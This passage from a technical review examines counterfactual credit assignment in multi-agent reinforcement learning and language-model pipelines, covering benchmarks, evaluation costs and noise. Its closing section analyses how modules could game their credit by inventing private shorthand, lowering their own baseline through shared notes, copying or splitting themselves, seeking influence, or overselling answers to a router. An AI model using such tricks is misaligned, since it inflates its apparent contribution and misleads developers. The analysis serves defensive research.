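| Tiny warehouse (the smallest size), 4 robots | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

COMA did worse than any other method on the speaker-listener task, which is the closest of these benchmarks to a two-module pipeline. It did not find even a mediocre strategy that earns about −17.

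*SMIX(λ)* (2019) reports that COMA coped when both sides had the same number of identical units but failed with mixed units or unequal sides. Other studies don't show the same pattern, which would be discouraging for pipelines if it held, since their modules usually differ. COMA failed with two Stalkers against one Spine Crawler in *SMIX(λ)*, but won 98% of those battles in tests by Samvelyan and colleagues. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, its only competitive StarCraft result came from a map with mixed units.

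### Errors in the critic

COMA's learned critic estimates both the value of the action taken and the baseline subtracted from it to compute the advantage. An error in the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, but an error in the action's value does, because it depends on the action.

The StarCraft unit has three possible actions, with true values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the critic has had few examples of the best action and estimates its value at 0.4, the baseline drops from 0.46 to 0.36, and the advantages become +0.04, +0.14 and −0.26. The average push toward the best action falls from 0.088 to 0.008, while the push toward the second-best rises from 0.02 to 0.07, so the unit mostly learns to attack the wrong enemy. If the first term of the advantage had been the real outcome, with the same faulty critic supplying only the baseline, the average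 push toward the best action would have stayed at 0.088.

In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) tested Dr.Reinforce, which does not use a critic. It assumes the reward function is known and computes the aristocrat utility from it at every step. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict rewards but uses its predictions only in the subtracted term. Predicting the reward for one step is ordinary regression, whereas COMA's critic has to predict all future rewards, with training targets that change as the critic and the agents change.

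The experiments used two tasks on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of each method. In the rover task, a team has to cover as many landmarks as it has members, and the reward depends on how far each landmark is from the nearest rover. In the predator–prey task, the team earns a bonus whenever at least one predator is within one cell of the randomly moving prey. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned well. In larger teams, both fell short, though Dr.ReinforceR did better than COMA, and Dr.Reinforce with exact rewards kept earning high returns. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the shared reward.

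This comparison is weaker support for exact difference rewards than it appears, because it changes more than the critic. The paper's proof treats everything the method subtracts as independent of the agent's current action. That holds for the average subtracted at the current step, but not for the averages subtracted later, because the current action affects which situations come later. In any later situation, the agent's reward minus its average over the agent's possible actions is zero on average, however good or bad the situation is. As the method is written, the later terms therefore add only noise, and each agent learns on average only from the immediate effect of its action.

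A short horizon may be enough for rovers, because each step toward an uncovered landmark immediately improves the reward, but it would not be enough for a decomposer, whose sub-questions receive no reward until the solver has answered them. The short horizon also makes the learning problem easier than COMA's, which may explain some of the advantage over COMA.

### Checking the estimates

Castellini and colleagues also compared both networks' predictions with true values. They used one set of situations and actions from the trained agents' play and another drawn uniformly from all possibilities. The second set matters because a counterfactual requires values for actions the agents seldom take. For COMA, they approximated the true values with 100 new runs from each starting point.

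The critic's errors were generally larger than the reward network's, relative to the range of values each had to predict. The critic overestimated most values in the rover task and underestimated most in the predator–prey task. The reward network was accurate for predators, but it predicted unfamiliar actions poorly for larger teams of rovers, which matches its weaker results with those teams.

However, a low error did not guarantee useful credit. With many predators, COMA's critic became very accurate, but the team played badly. If none of a predator's actions ever bring the prey into view, a critic can correctly predict a return near zero for every action, which gives the predator no reason to prefer one over another.

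Another test recalculated the difference rewards 1,000 times with artificial noise added to the rewards. Symmetric noise mostly cancelled out. Noise that erased some rewards distorted the credit more, especially for the rovers, whose rewards are rarely zero.

These tests check the inputs to the credit calculation, and the noise test checks how errors in those inputs affect the credit. None of them measures whether the agents with the most credit were the ones the team most needed. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang argues that a critic's estimates are only proxies until someone calibrates them against actual interventions, such as restoring a situation and trying another action. This is easy in a simulator of a small grid world. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a language-model pipeline, comparing C3 and a critic against fresh runs.

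### Noise and cautious partners

Papoudakis and colleagues blame COMA's poor results on high variance in its counterfactual advantage. The variance can be high even with a perfect critic, because the baseline removes the noise from other agents but not the noise from the agent's own choices. Kuba and colleagues prove that the noise from other agents can grow in proportion to their number.

In one example, an agent takes one action 80% of the time and each of two others 10% of the time. The actions' values are 2, 1 and 100, respectively, so the baseline, which is the expected value, is 11.7 and the advantages are −9.7, −10.7 and +88.3. Nine times out of ten, the update makes the action the agent just took modestly less likely, and one time in ten it makes the best action much more likely. Raising the baseline to about 43.7 reduces the variance of the step from 1,015 to 673. With baselines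 chosen this way, COMA also did better on three StarCraft maps.

But noise from the other agents can't be the main reason that COMA trails MAA2C, because MAA2C's baseline doesn't remove it either. With exact values, COMA should usually be less noisy than MAA2C, so the variance that Papoudakis and colleagues observed probably comes at least partly from the critic.

A third explanation is relative overgeneralization, in which agents settle for an action that works tolerably with whatever their partners do. One of the matrix games in the same comparison illustrates it. Two agents each choose one of three actions, with these rewards for the team:

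| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent plays 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best result, 11, requires action 3. But while the partner is still choosing at random, action 3 earns −6.3 on average and action 1 earns 3.7, so the agent learns to avoid action 3. A perfect team would earn 275 over 25 rounds. All nine methods averaged between 170 and 195, and COMA earned 185. COMA was as prone to this problem as the others, so the problem is a poor explanation for its lower scores elsewhere. The game has only one situation and nine joint actions, so COMA's critic has very little to learn.

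### Shapley credit in StarCraft

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces COMA's comparison with an estimated Shapley value. A central critic predicts the team's value, and the program asks it for new predictions with the actions of some agents set to zero. It samples five groups of agents for each agent at every step and averages the marginal contributions. Each agent then learns to predict its own Shapley credit and chooses actions with high predictions. The table gives average win percentages on six maps, including those of SQDDPG, an earlier Shapley method:

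| Units | COMA | SQDDPG | QMIX | Shapley counterfactual credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines on each side | 96 | 65 | 100 | 99 |
| 8 Marines on each side | 100 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 45 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 15 | 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 3 | 1 | 67 | 90 |
| The same team against one extra Zealot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

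The new method averages about 78%, compared with 76% for QMIX, 43% for COMA and 36% for SQDDPG. The new method and SQDDPG both use Shapley values, so using a Shapley value alone does not ensure a high score. The two methods estimate the value of smaller teams differently, and that seems to matter more than the formula they share.

The paper explains the results by how much cooperation each map needs. It attributes the two clear wins to cooperation, and says the method lost on the Colossus map because every agent simply has to attack the Colossus first. This explanation is plausible, but the paper applies it inconsistently. It says the Marine maps need hardly any cooperation when every method does well on them, but calls cooperation relatively important on the same maps when removing the Shapley average makes the method worse. That ablation covered only the three easiest maps, so it doesn't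 show whether Shapley averaging caused the wins on the harder ones.

### Where counterfactual baselines stand now

The most recent results here are from Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They put COMA and its rivals into the same PPO training program, so that as far as possible only the advantage differed, and ran each method five times on 11 tasks. Six tasks came from SMACv2, a newer version of the benchmark with much more randomness. Averaged over tasks, the win percentages were:

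| Method | Five original SMAC tasks | Six SMACv2 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| COMA | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| IPPO, independent agents | 94.1 | 40.7 |
| MAPPO, one advantage for the whole team | 90.5 | 47.0 |
| MACA, a mixture of baselines | 96.9 | 71.8 |

COMA never won more than 7% of battles on any task. MACA, the new method, uses a weighted mix of three baselines. The first averages over the agent's own actions, as COMA does, the second over every agent's actions, and the third over the actions of the agent and the teammates that an attention network scores as most closely related to it. The weights add up to one and change with the situation. All three baselines average over the agent's own action, so the mix leaves the average gradient unchanged. MACA's lead of about 25 points on SMACv2 is therefore good evidence that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal in practice, even when it doesn't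 change what the team is learning to maximize.

COMA's baseline is useful in that mixture. Removing it lowered MACA's win rate from 75.8% to 61.9% on a map with ten agents, and from 87.0% to 78.1% on a map with five. Used alone with the same attention-based critic, COMA's baseline won less than 1% of games on each map. The team-wide baseline alone won 55.8% on the ten-agent map and 79.2% on the five-agent map.

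These last figures are hard to reconcile with any of the explanations above, so the cause of COMA's well-established weak record remains uncertain. According to the paper's formula, the two single-baseline versions differ only in a term that doesn't affect the average step, so a faulty critic should have affected both equally. The code may calculate the first term differently in the two versions, or COMA may need other settings. Training time could also matter. On the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, COMA won 0.5% of battles after 8 million steps in Zhao and Xie's experiment. In the earlier comparison, it came close to the highest return on that map after up to 40 million steps.

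### What a win can reveal about roles

All these benchmarks score the team's result, so they can show whether a credit rule speeds up learning or works with larger teams, which is relevant to absorption that hurts the team. But role absorption also requires that a designer has assigned the jobs beforehand, which is rare in these tasks. Castellini and colleagues state that it doesn't matter which rover covers which landmark. Samvelyan and colleagues trained one network to control every unit, with each unit's identifying number included in the input, so identical units are interchangeable except where their circumstances differ.

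Where agents do have different jobs, the rules of the game usually keep them to those jobs, a limit that language-model modules don't have. In StarCraft, Marines attack but can't heal, which is the job of the unarmed Medivac. The speaker in the speaker–listener task can send signals but can't move, so it can't do the listener's job even if that would improve the score.

Some roles in StarCraft are tactical. On the maps with Stalkers and Zealots, *Shapley Counterfactual Credits* describes successful teams in which the Zealots stand in front and draw fire while the Stalkers shoot from behind. But the benchmark, SMAC, counts a win the same way if the Stalkers do all the fighting and the Zealots stand idle. SMAC can save replays, so a researcher could measure how often each unit did its expected job.

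A small change would make the rover task a test of absorption. A researcher could assign each rover a landmark, leave the reward unchanged, and record which rover covers which landmark. If two rovers swapped landmarks, the team reward and each rover's difference reward would stay the same. Neither reward would give the rovers an incentive to return to their assigned landmarks unless the swap had made their journeys longer.

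## What counterfactual credit costs and how noisy it is

Calculating counterfactual credit in an AI pipeline usually requires language models to write new text, which is slow and expensive. The number of extra runs depends mainly on the credit rule and the number of modules.

### Counting the evaluations

Here, an evaluation is one scored run of a $K$-module pipeline with something changed. Leave-one-out credit takes one evaluation per module, plus the original run. Exact Shapley credit takes $2^K$ evaluations because it needs the value of every coalition. The usual approximation adds modules one at a time in random orders. Each order takes $K$ evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per module. At each decision point, when a module is about to write a message, C3 tries $n$ alternative messages and runs the pipeline to the end $c$ times from each, which takes $nc$ evaluations.

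| Method | Evaluations | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $K$ | 5 | 10 |
| Exact Shapley | $2^K$ | 32 | 1,024 |
| Shapley from 100 sampled orders | $100K$ | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 alternatives with 4 continuations each | $16K$ | 80 | 160 |

The first three rows show how many evaluations it takes to credit one attempt at one problem. Chen and colleagues used training batches of 128 problems with eight runs each, or 1,024 runs. At that batch size, exact Shapley credit for a ten-module pipeline would take more than a million evaluations per batch.

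Commercial systems can be much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reportedly coordinates up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, according to Zhang's survey of orchestration. Leave-one-out credit for every subagent would take 300 evaluations per attempt, or 2,400 for a GRPO group of eight attempts. Exact Shapley credit would take about $2 \times 10^{90}$ evaluations per attempt.

### Sampling error in Shapley credit

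If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then limits how far an estimate $\hat\phi_i$ from $m$ independent random orders can stray from the true Shapley value:

$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

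orders are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, $m$ is 738. That means 3,690 evaluations for five modules and 7,380 for ten. With 100 orders, the guaranteed margin is only 0.27. Even a margin of 0.1 is wide for a ten-module pipeline, where the Shapley values of a successful run add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.1.

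Both totals are far above the 32 and 1,024 evaluations that exact Shapley credit takes, but those counts assume that each evaluation gives a coalition's expected reward, while a single run shows only a success or a failure. With one run per coalition, the standard error of a module's Shapley value can reach 0.23 with five modules and 0.11 with ten. Reducing the 95% margin to about 0.1 could take 21 runs per coalition with five modules (672 in all) and five runs per coalition with ten modules (5,120 in all). Hoeffding's bound already covers this noise, because the difference between two single runs also lies between −1 and 1.

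The bound is deliberately pessimistic. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 100 orders would give the same margin. For pipelines of five to ten modules, computing usefully precise Shapley credit by any method takes at least hundreds of runs per problem.

### Only later modules run again

An evaluation usually takes less computation than a full run. If a program changes the message of module $k$ in a chain of $K$ modules, the earlier messages stay the same and only the $K-k$ later modules have to be rerun. Removing each module in turn therefore takes $K(K-1)/2$ new messages. For five modules that is 10 messages, the equivalent of two full runs, and for ten it is 45, or four and a half runs. Early modules account for most of these messages, since checking a planner at the start of a long chain means regenerating almost everything after it. Checking the last module requires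 no new messages.

C3's training tree takes advantage of this by using two first messages and four replies to each. It needs 10 messages per problem, while eight independent runs would take 16. In the experiment with the 2,048-token limit, Chen and colleagues report 120.0 million training tokens for C3 and 191.9 million for MAPPO, a saving of 37%. This is almost exactly the saving expected from the message counts. With three modules, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

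The saving comes from trying two first messages instead of eight, not from the credit formula, so a shared reward could use the same tree and save the same amount. Careful comparisons in long chains don't save messages. Giving every module four alternatives with four continuations each takes 180 messages for a chain of five and 760 for a chain of ten, while eight independent runs take 40 and 80.

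### How noisy the credit for one message is

Chen and colleagues derive the noise in C3's credit from the number of runs. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the final reward after a given message. The average of $c$ continuations has variance $\sigma^2/c$. The baseline, which averages the other $n-1$ messages, adds $\sigma^2/((n-1)c)$. If the decision point has a budget of $B = nc$ runs, the total is

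$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}.$$

Suppose each message leads to success half the time, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Four messages with four continuations each use 16 runs and give a credit estimate with a variance of 0.083 (standard deviation 0.29). If one message were truly 0.1 better than the average, the estimate would usually be too noisy to show it. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 533 runs at that decision point. Training can use noisier credit than this because it averages over many problems.

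In pipelines of 2 to 10 decision points, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the formula's prediction. The formula has no term for the number of modules, but with a fixed total budget, a longer pipeline gets fewer runs per decision point. If a program splits eight runs evenly over five decision points, each gets fewer than the two needed for a comparison.

The formula treats the sampled messages as fixed, so it omits the noise from which messages happen to be drawn for comparison. If the messages' true values have variance $S$, this noise adds $S/(n-1)$ to the total variance. For a given budget, the formula alone gives the lowest noise at $n = 2$, but the added term can make a larger $n$ better. In the two-module pipeline with 16 runs, the measured variances imply a total of about 0.100 for two messages, 0.056 for four and 0.064 for eight, so four would be the best of these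 choices.

Monitoring a module takes far fewer runs than crediting its individual messages. If a developer runs 200 fixed questions once with the module and once without it, the average difference reward has a standard error of at most 0.05. A fall from 0.4 to 0, like the solver's in the hypothetical pipeline, would be obvious after these 400 runs.

### Why credit fades in longer pipelines

To test whether the credit is repeatable, Chen and colleagues sampled four messages from the first module on each of 500 problems and ran the rest of the pipeline four times from each message. They ranked the messages using two of the four runs, ranked them again using the other two, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings always agree, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the table, signal is the variance of the messages' true values, and noise is the variance of a four-run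 average.

| Pipeline | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 modules | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| The same 2 modules, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of 3 modules | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Chain of 5 modules | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of 10 modules | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

With ten modules, the two rankings are practically unrelated. Because each half uses two runs instead of four, its noise is twice the figure in the table, and the expected reliability is $S/(S+2N)$, where $S$ is the signal and $N$ the noise. This formula matches all six measured values to within 0.04, and it shows that most of the loss in reliability comes from the shrinking signal. Going from two modules to ten, the rise in noise alone would have lowered reliability to about 0.44, while the drop in signal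 alone would have lowered it to about 0.06.

The first module in the ten-module chain only restates the problem, so one competent restatement is about as good as another. The later critic, reviser, checker and verifier can also repair early mistakes. More continuations would help, but by the same formula, matching the two-module chain's reliability would take roughly 230 per message instead of four.

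These results cover only the opening message, and a module closer to the final answer might have a much stronger signal. They also exclude problems where either half gave all four messages the same score, which made up 31% to 67% of problems, depending on the pipeline. Still, even a three-module chain had a reliability of only 0.16, and using a larger model with 8 billion parameters raised it only to 0.26.

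Overlap between roles probably makes this worse. If later modules can redo an earlier module's job, the earlier module's messages have less effect on the final score. Its credit would therefore be hardest to measure when other modules are absorbing its work.

### Overheads in SHARP and CCPO

*Who Deserves the Reward?* measures what SHARP's masking adds to training. It varies the share of worker calls that get a counterfactual check, and gives the rest zero marginal credit:

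| | No calls checked | All calls checked |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per batch | 684 seconds | 1,345 seconds |
| Tokens per question after training | about 9,100 | about 8,300 |
| Accuracy on MuSiQue | 47.00% | 50.76% |

The counterfactual checks nearly double the training time, though the paper calls the overhead modest. If each of the 180 training steps processes one batch, the checks add about 33 hours on a cluster of 64 GPUs. The trained system uses about 9% fewer tokens per question, which could eventually offset the extra computation in a heavily used product. Checking several workers in parallel shortens the added time but doesn't reduce the computation.

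The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time was well spent, because the version without checks didn't get the same amount of time to make more attempts. Checking fewer calls adds noise and can also give the shared reward relatively more weight. If a program skips half the calls at random and gives them zero marginal credit, the average marginal credit is half as large. Doubling the credit on the calls it does check would correct for this.

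CCPO's four joint attempts take 8 messages, and its four solo answers raise the total to 12. That means 50% more text, if messages are equally long, and twice as many answers to grade. Training with a shared reward could use the same 12 messages for six joint attempts. Li and colleagues plot validation accuracy against training compute for one pass through the data, but they do this to measure overhead and do not claim that CCPO performs better at equal compute.

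### Cheaper substitutes and what they lose

A learned critic needs no new runs once trained, but it ranked messages far less accurately than C3 did. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the critic's rank correlation never rose above 0.45, even with more training data, while the lower bound of C3's interval was 0.59. The modules were frozen during this test, but in real training they keep changing, and a critic would also have to be updated as they change.

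Other methods, such as Dr. MAMR and COSAC, pool similar messages so that a few runs can inform the credit of many messages. Pooling assumes that similar messages have similar effects, which is risky for role absorption. "Which river flows through that city?" and "Which river flows through Warsaw?" are nearly the same sentence, but only the second contains a planted answer. If both fall into one group, they get the same estimated value.

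AT-GRPO, which Chen and colleagues discuss as a related method, samples several messages from the same context, scores each one immediately and continues only from the best one. This avoids generating most of the later text, but it requires a way to check intermediate messages, and the scores don't account for what each message leads to.

A language model can also judge which module deserves credit. SEPO's two modules rate themselves and each other, which requires no counterfactual runs. Li and colleagues compared SEPO with CCPO under the GSPO training algorithm, using five tests for each of three model setups. Each method scored higher in six of the fifteen comparisons, and they tied in three. The ratings may be as informative as the extra runs, but it's equally possible that neither adds much to the correctness reward. The scores don't show which is true, because the experiment didn't check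 the ratings against what happened when a module was removed.

*CASI* checked its evaluator's estimates against replays. The evaluator was right about whether an action helped or hurt 59% of the time, not much better than a coin flip. Until someone publishes a similar check for judges in a pipeline with assigned roles, a developer should test a sample of the judge's credits against re-runs before training on them.

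### Re-runs that do not match the original

Re-running is a good reference only if the new run starts from the same state as the old one. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this with agents that fix bugs in real software projects. A program started a fresh copy of the project, repeated the recorded commands up to a point 30% or 70% of the way through the run, and then let either the same model or a different one continue. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% gave the same return code, which shows whether a command succeeded. Matching codes don't guarantee identical files, but this is good evidence that a program can rebuild a self-contained software environment. A live website or a shared database would be harder to restore.

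A much larger error came from reusing old records instead of running the agents again. After an early switch to a different model, only 3% to 8% of the recorded later steps matched the real run. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own recorded run on the same bug. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where the predicted or actual result was a success. There were only five such cases because the agents fixed at most 3% of the bugs.

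SHARP's masking uses a similar shortcut. It hides one worker's result but keeps what the other workers did, even though the planner might have given them different subtasks without that result. This reduces the compute needed, but the credit is then based on a run that might never have happened. The error is probably smaller in SHARP than in these experiments, because hiding one result is a smaller change than replacing a whole model.

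Models can also produce different text when nothing has changed. Gonuguntla set the models to always choose the most probable token, which should make their output repeatable. But when the same model continued from the same point, it departed from its original actions in 90% to 96% of cases on one server setup and in about half on another.

The cause is usually rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on what else the GPU is processing and on the kernels, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

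*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this affects credit for single tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems. The experiment replaced a token with the model's second choice, completed both versions, and compared how often they reached the right answer. One method continued from the model's saved internal state, while the other fed the text back in, as C3 and most similar methods do. The two methods disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative for 34% to 49% of the tokens. Repeated runs of the first method disagreed on 9% to 23%. With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, the disagreement disappeared.

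These rates come from tokens where the model was nearly undecided, excluding those with zero credit under every method. Most disagreements were between zero and a small credit, and complete reversals occurred in at most 6.2% of cases. Because the differences average close to zero, they matter less for training than for picking out individual cases. When Matteson selected the tokens with the largest effects, the two methods' selections overlapped by 34% to 90%, depending on the model and settings. A developer who uses credit to flag particular runs for inspection should therefore compute it twice and check whether the same runs come up.

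## How modules can game counterfactual credit

A decomposer that plants answers earns more credit because the pipeline scores higher. A module can also earn more credit while the score stays flat or falls, by changing how much of the result the calculation attributes to it. No published experiment seems to show language-model modules learning to do this when trained on counterfactual credit. The dangers of private formats, lowered baselines and copying follow from the formulas. Experiments have shown, however, that language models often overrate their own work and that some adjust their effort to their share of a reward.

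The rule for baselines helps to sort these tricks. Subtracting a term from the team reward doesn't change what training favours, as long as the term doesn't depend on the module's own output. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove this for both pipelines and agents working in parallel. If the module's output can influence the term, training will favour outputs that lower it.

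### Becoming indispensable

Suppose the decomposer drifts into a private shorthand and the solver learns to read it. The solver then sees few plain questions in training and gets worse at them. In the hypothetical pipeline where the pair answers 50% of questions correctly, the solver's score without the decomposer might fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The decomposer's difference reward would then rise from 0.3 to 0.45 and its Shapley value from 0.2 to 0.275, although the pipeline answers no more questions correctly.

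An ordinary policy gradient would not train the decomposer to use shorthand in order to weaken the solver, because each update accounts only for the solver as it is now. When training compares a shorthand message with a plain one, it subtracts the same solver-alone score from both. The solver declines many updates later, through its own learning, and no update to the decomposer credits the shorthand for that decline. The shorthand could still spread for other reasons, such as a token limit that rewards brevity, and the extra credit would then be a side effect.

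Some setups do create the incentive. If a developer trains several decomposers and keeps the one with the highest average credit, the selection acts on everything that happened during training, including the damage to the solver. The incentive also arises if the modules share a memory across many tasks and training rewards each module for its total credit. A decomposer could then raise its credit in later tasks by teaching the solver a code in the first.

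Only rules that remove a module are exposed. C3's alternative messages would be in shorthand too, so the dependence would earn nothing.

The closest evidence comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026). In its text game, each agent must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can identify the unsafe option, by paying for a query, and post a warning. In the standard version, the unsafe option always looked best. GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score, exploited this pattern. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, because the agents avoided the best-looking option instead of querying. When Malenfant removed the pattern but kept the prompts, success fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option became the unsafe one, it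 fell to zero. The convention came from the data rather than from a code between agents, and GEPA was maximizing the game's score, not counterfactual credit. Still, the result shows that a perfect team score can depend on a convention that fails when the data changes.

The usual countermeasure is to vary the conditions. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes randomizing role order to prevent habits such as the planner always speaking first. A developer could also pair the decomposer with older or unrelated solvers during training. A private shorthand would then lower the team reward immediately, so even a myopic gradient would discourage it.

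### Lowering the baseline

In CCPO, the Solver's solo attempts set the Thinker's baseline. If the pair gets 70% of problems right and the Solver alone gets 50%, the Thinker's average credit is 0.2. If the Solver deliberately got only 30% alone, the Thinker's credit would double to 0.4. But with separate weights, the Solver has no incentive to do this, because it would gain nothing from the Thinker's higher credit and would lose some of the reward that Li and colleagues give it for solo success.

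The trick increases a module's credit when the module can affect its own baseline. Suppose CCPO's joint and solo attempts share a notes file that nobody resets. An ordinary note leaves the scores at 0.7 and 0.5, for a credit of 0.2. A note that helps a Solver who has the Thinker's message but confuses one working alone might leave them at 0.7 and 0.2, for a credit of 0.5. Training with a myopic gradient would teach the module to write the second note, because the note itself lowers the solo score that is subtracted. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming that any system has hidden state unless someone can show that the record captures everything relevant or that the program redraws it. In this case, that assumption protects against manipulation as well as error.

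SHARP's planner may be able to game its credit in a similar way. Its extra reward depends on whether the final answer would have been wrong without a worker's result, and the planner itself writes that answer. Suppose the planner could answer a question from memory, and a worker also answers it correctly. If the planner's early messages mention the answer, the final answer stays correct when the worker's result is hidden, so the planner gets no extra credit. If the planner instead writes that it will answer only from the worker's report, the masked run fails. With SHARP's weights of 0.9 and $\lambda = 1$, the planner's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.8 for the same final answer. This assumes that the masked run keeps the planner's earlier messages. A designer who wants grounded answers might welcome this behaviour, but rewarding it would also encourage calls to workers that add nothing. Nobody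 has reported the behaviour in a trained planner.

The remedy is to keep the module's output from affecting the subtracted term. One way is to run every counterfactual in a fresh environment and have a frozen copy write the masked answer from the question and the other workers' results. Ben-Gal and Tong give no guarantee for credit computed as the difference between two critic predictions, because one of them depends on the module's output. A module trained on this difference could learn to write whatever the critic overrates.

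### Copying and splitting

Shapley credit depends on how many members the team has, so a participant may gain by appearing as several. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study sellers of training data who duplicate their data under false identities. They prove that the Shapley value is not robust to this when contributions have diminishing returns. They compare it with the Banzhaf value, the unweighted average of a member's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other members.

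The table shows the total credit of module A, including its copies or parts, for a success worth 1:

| What A does | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can each do the whole task, and A adds one copy of itself | 0 → 0 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| A and B are both necessary, and A splits its job into two necessary parts | 1 → 2 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

With eight copies in the first case, A would receive 90% of the Shapley credit. A module can't raise its total leave-one-out credit by copying itself, but it can by splitting into parts, because each necessary part earns the full reward.

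A module can raise its credit by copying itself only when other modules compete for the same role. If a solver paired with a necessary decomposer copies itself, its total Shapley credit, including the copy's, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A pool of parallel workers is therefore more exposed to this tactic than a chain of modules with different roles.

Research on voting gives some idea of how much such tricks can gain. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) considers players who split their votes among several identities. Splitting always benefits the player when a decision must be unanimous. Finding a beneficial split is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but in experiments manipulation was easy for moderately large weights. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that the combined Shapley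 power of large players who split cannot exceed twice their share of the votes.

Unlike a module in a fixed pipeline, a planner that creates its own workers can add members to the team. SHARP gives the planner the average of its workers' credits, so extra workers don't automatically raise its reward, whereas a sum would give it an incentive to create more. *CASI* treats a single agent's actions as the members of the team, so an agent might gain more credit by repeating an action or breaking it into steps. These risks remain theoretical for trained language models.

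Duplicates are a worse problem for credit rules that don't use a counterfactual. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which two members of a group report the same finding. A rule that credits each member for its own success gives both full credit, while the Shapley rule splits the credit between them. Training with the own-success rule more than doubled an agent's F1 score when it worked alone, but groups of agents trained this way did worse than untrained groups. The obvious protection is to merge identical findings and count copies of one module as one member before dividing credit.

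### Seeking influence or selection

Some rules, such as Dr. MAMR's influence score, reward a module for changing what happens next, whether or not the change helps. Suppose a plain instruction succeeds 60% of the time and has an influence of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more forceful one, which the partner follows exactly, succeeds 57% of the time and has an influence of 1. If influence is added to the success rate with a weight of 0.1, the plain instruction scores 0.62 and the forceful one 0.67. Training with a myopic gradient would directly reinforce the forceful instruction, because the bonus depends on the message being updated. Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines avoid this problem because they measure influence only through the final reward.

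A related problem arises when several agents propose answers and a program called a router picks one. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a winner-take-all rule, which gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked. They prove that such an agent learns to maximize its own reward from being picked, including reward that its competitors would otherwise have earned. For example, let agent 1 be right 60% of the time and agent 2 80% of the time. If agent 1 learns to sound more convincing, the router may pick it 90% of the time instead of 50%:

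| | Picked 50% of the time | Picked 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Agent 1's winner-take-all reward | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Agent 1's difference reward | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The difference reward compares the team with agent 2 working alone, so it penalizes the overselling that winner-take-all encourages.

In eight small simulated systems with exact gradients, winner-take-all always did worse than the shared reward. With language models solving school mathematics problems, Ben-Gal and Tong could not detect winner-take-all's bias statistically. Their main training experiment could not have revealed manipulation, because the router picked among nine agents at random, so agents gained nothing by sounding convincing. The experiment did show that less noise can help. Agents trained on a removal-based signal beat agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons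 and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, no signal had a clear advantage.

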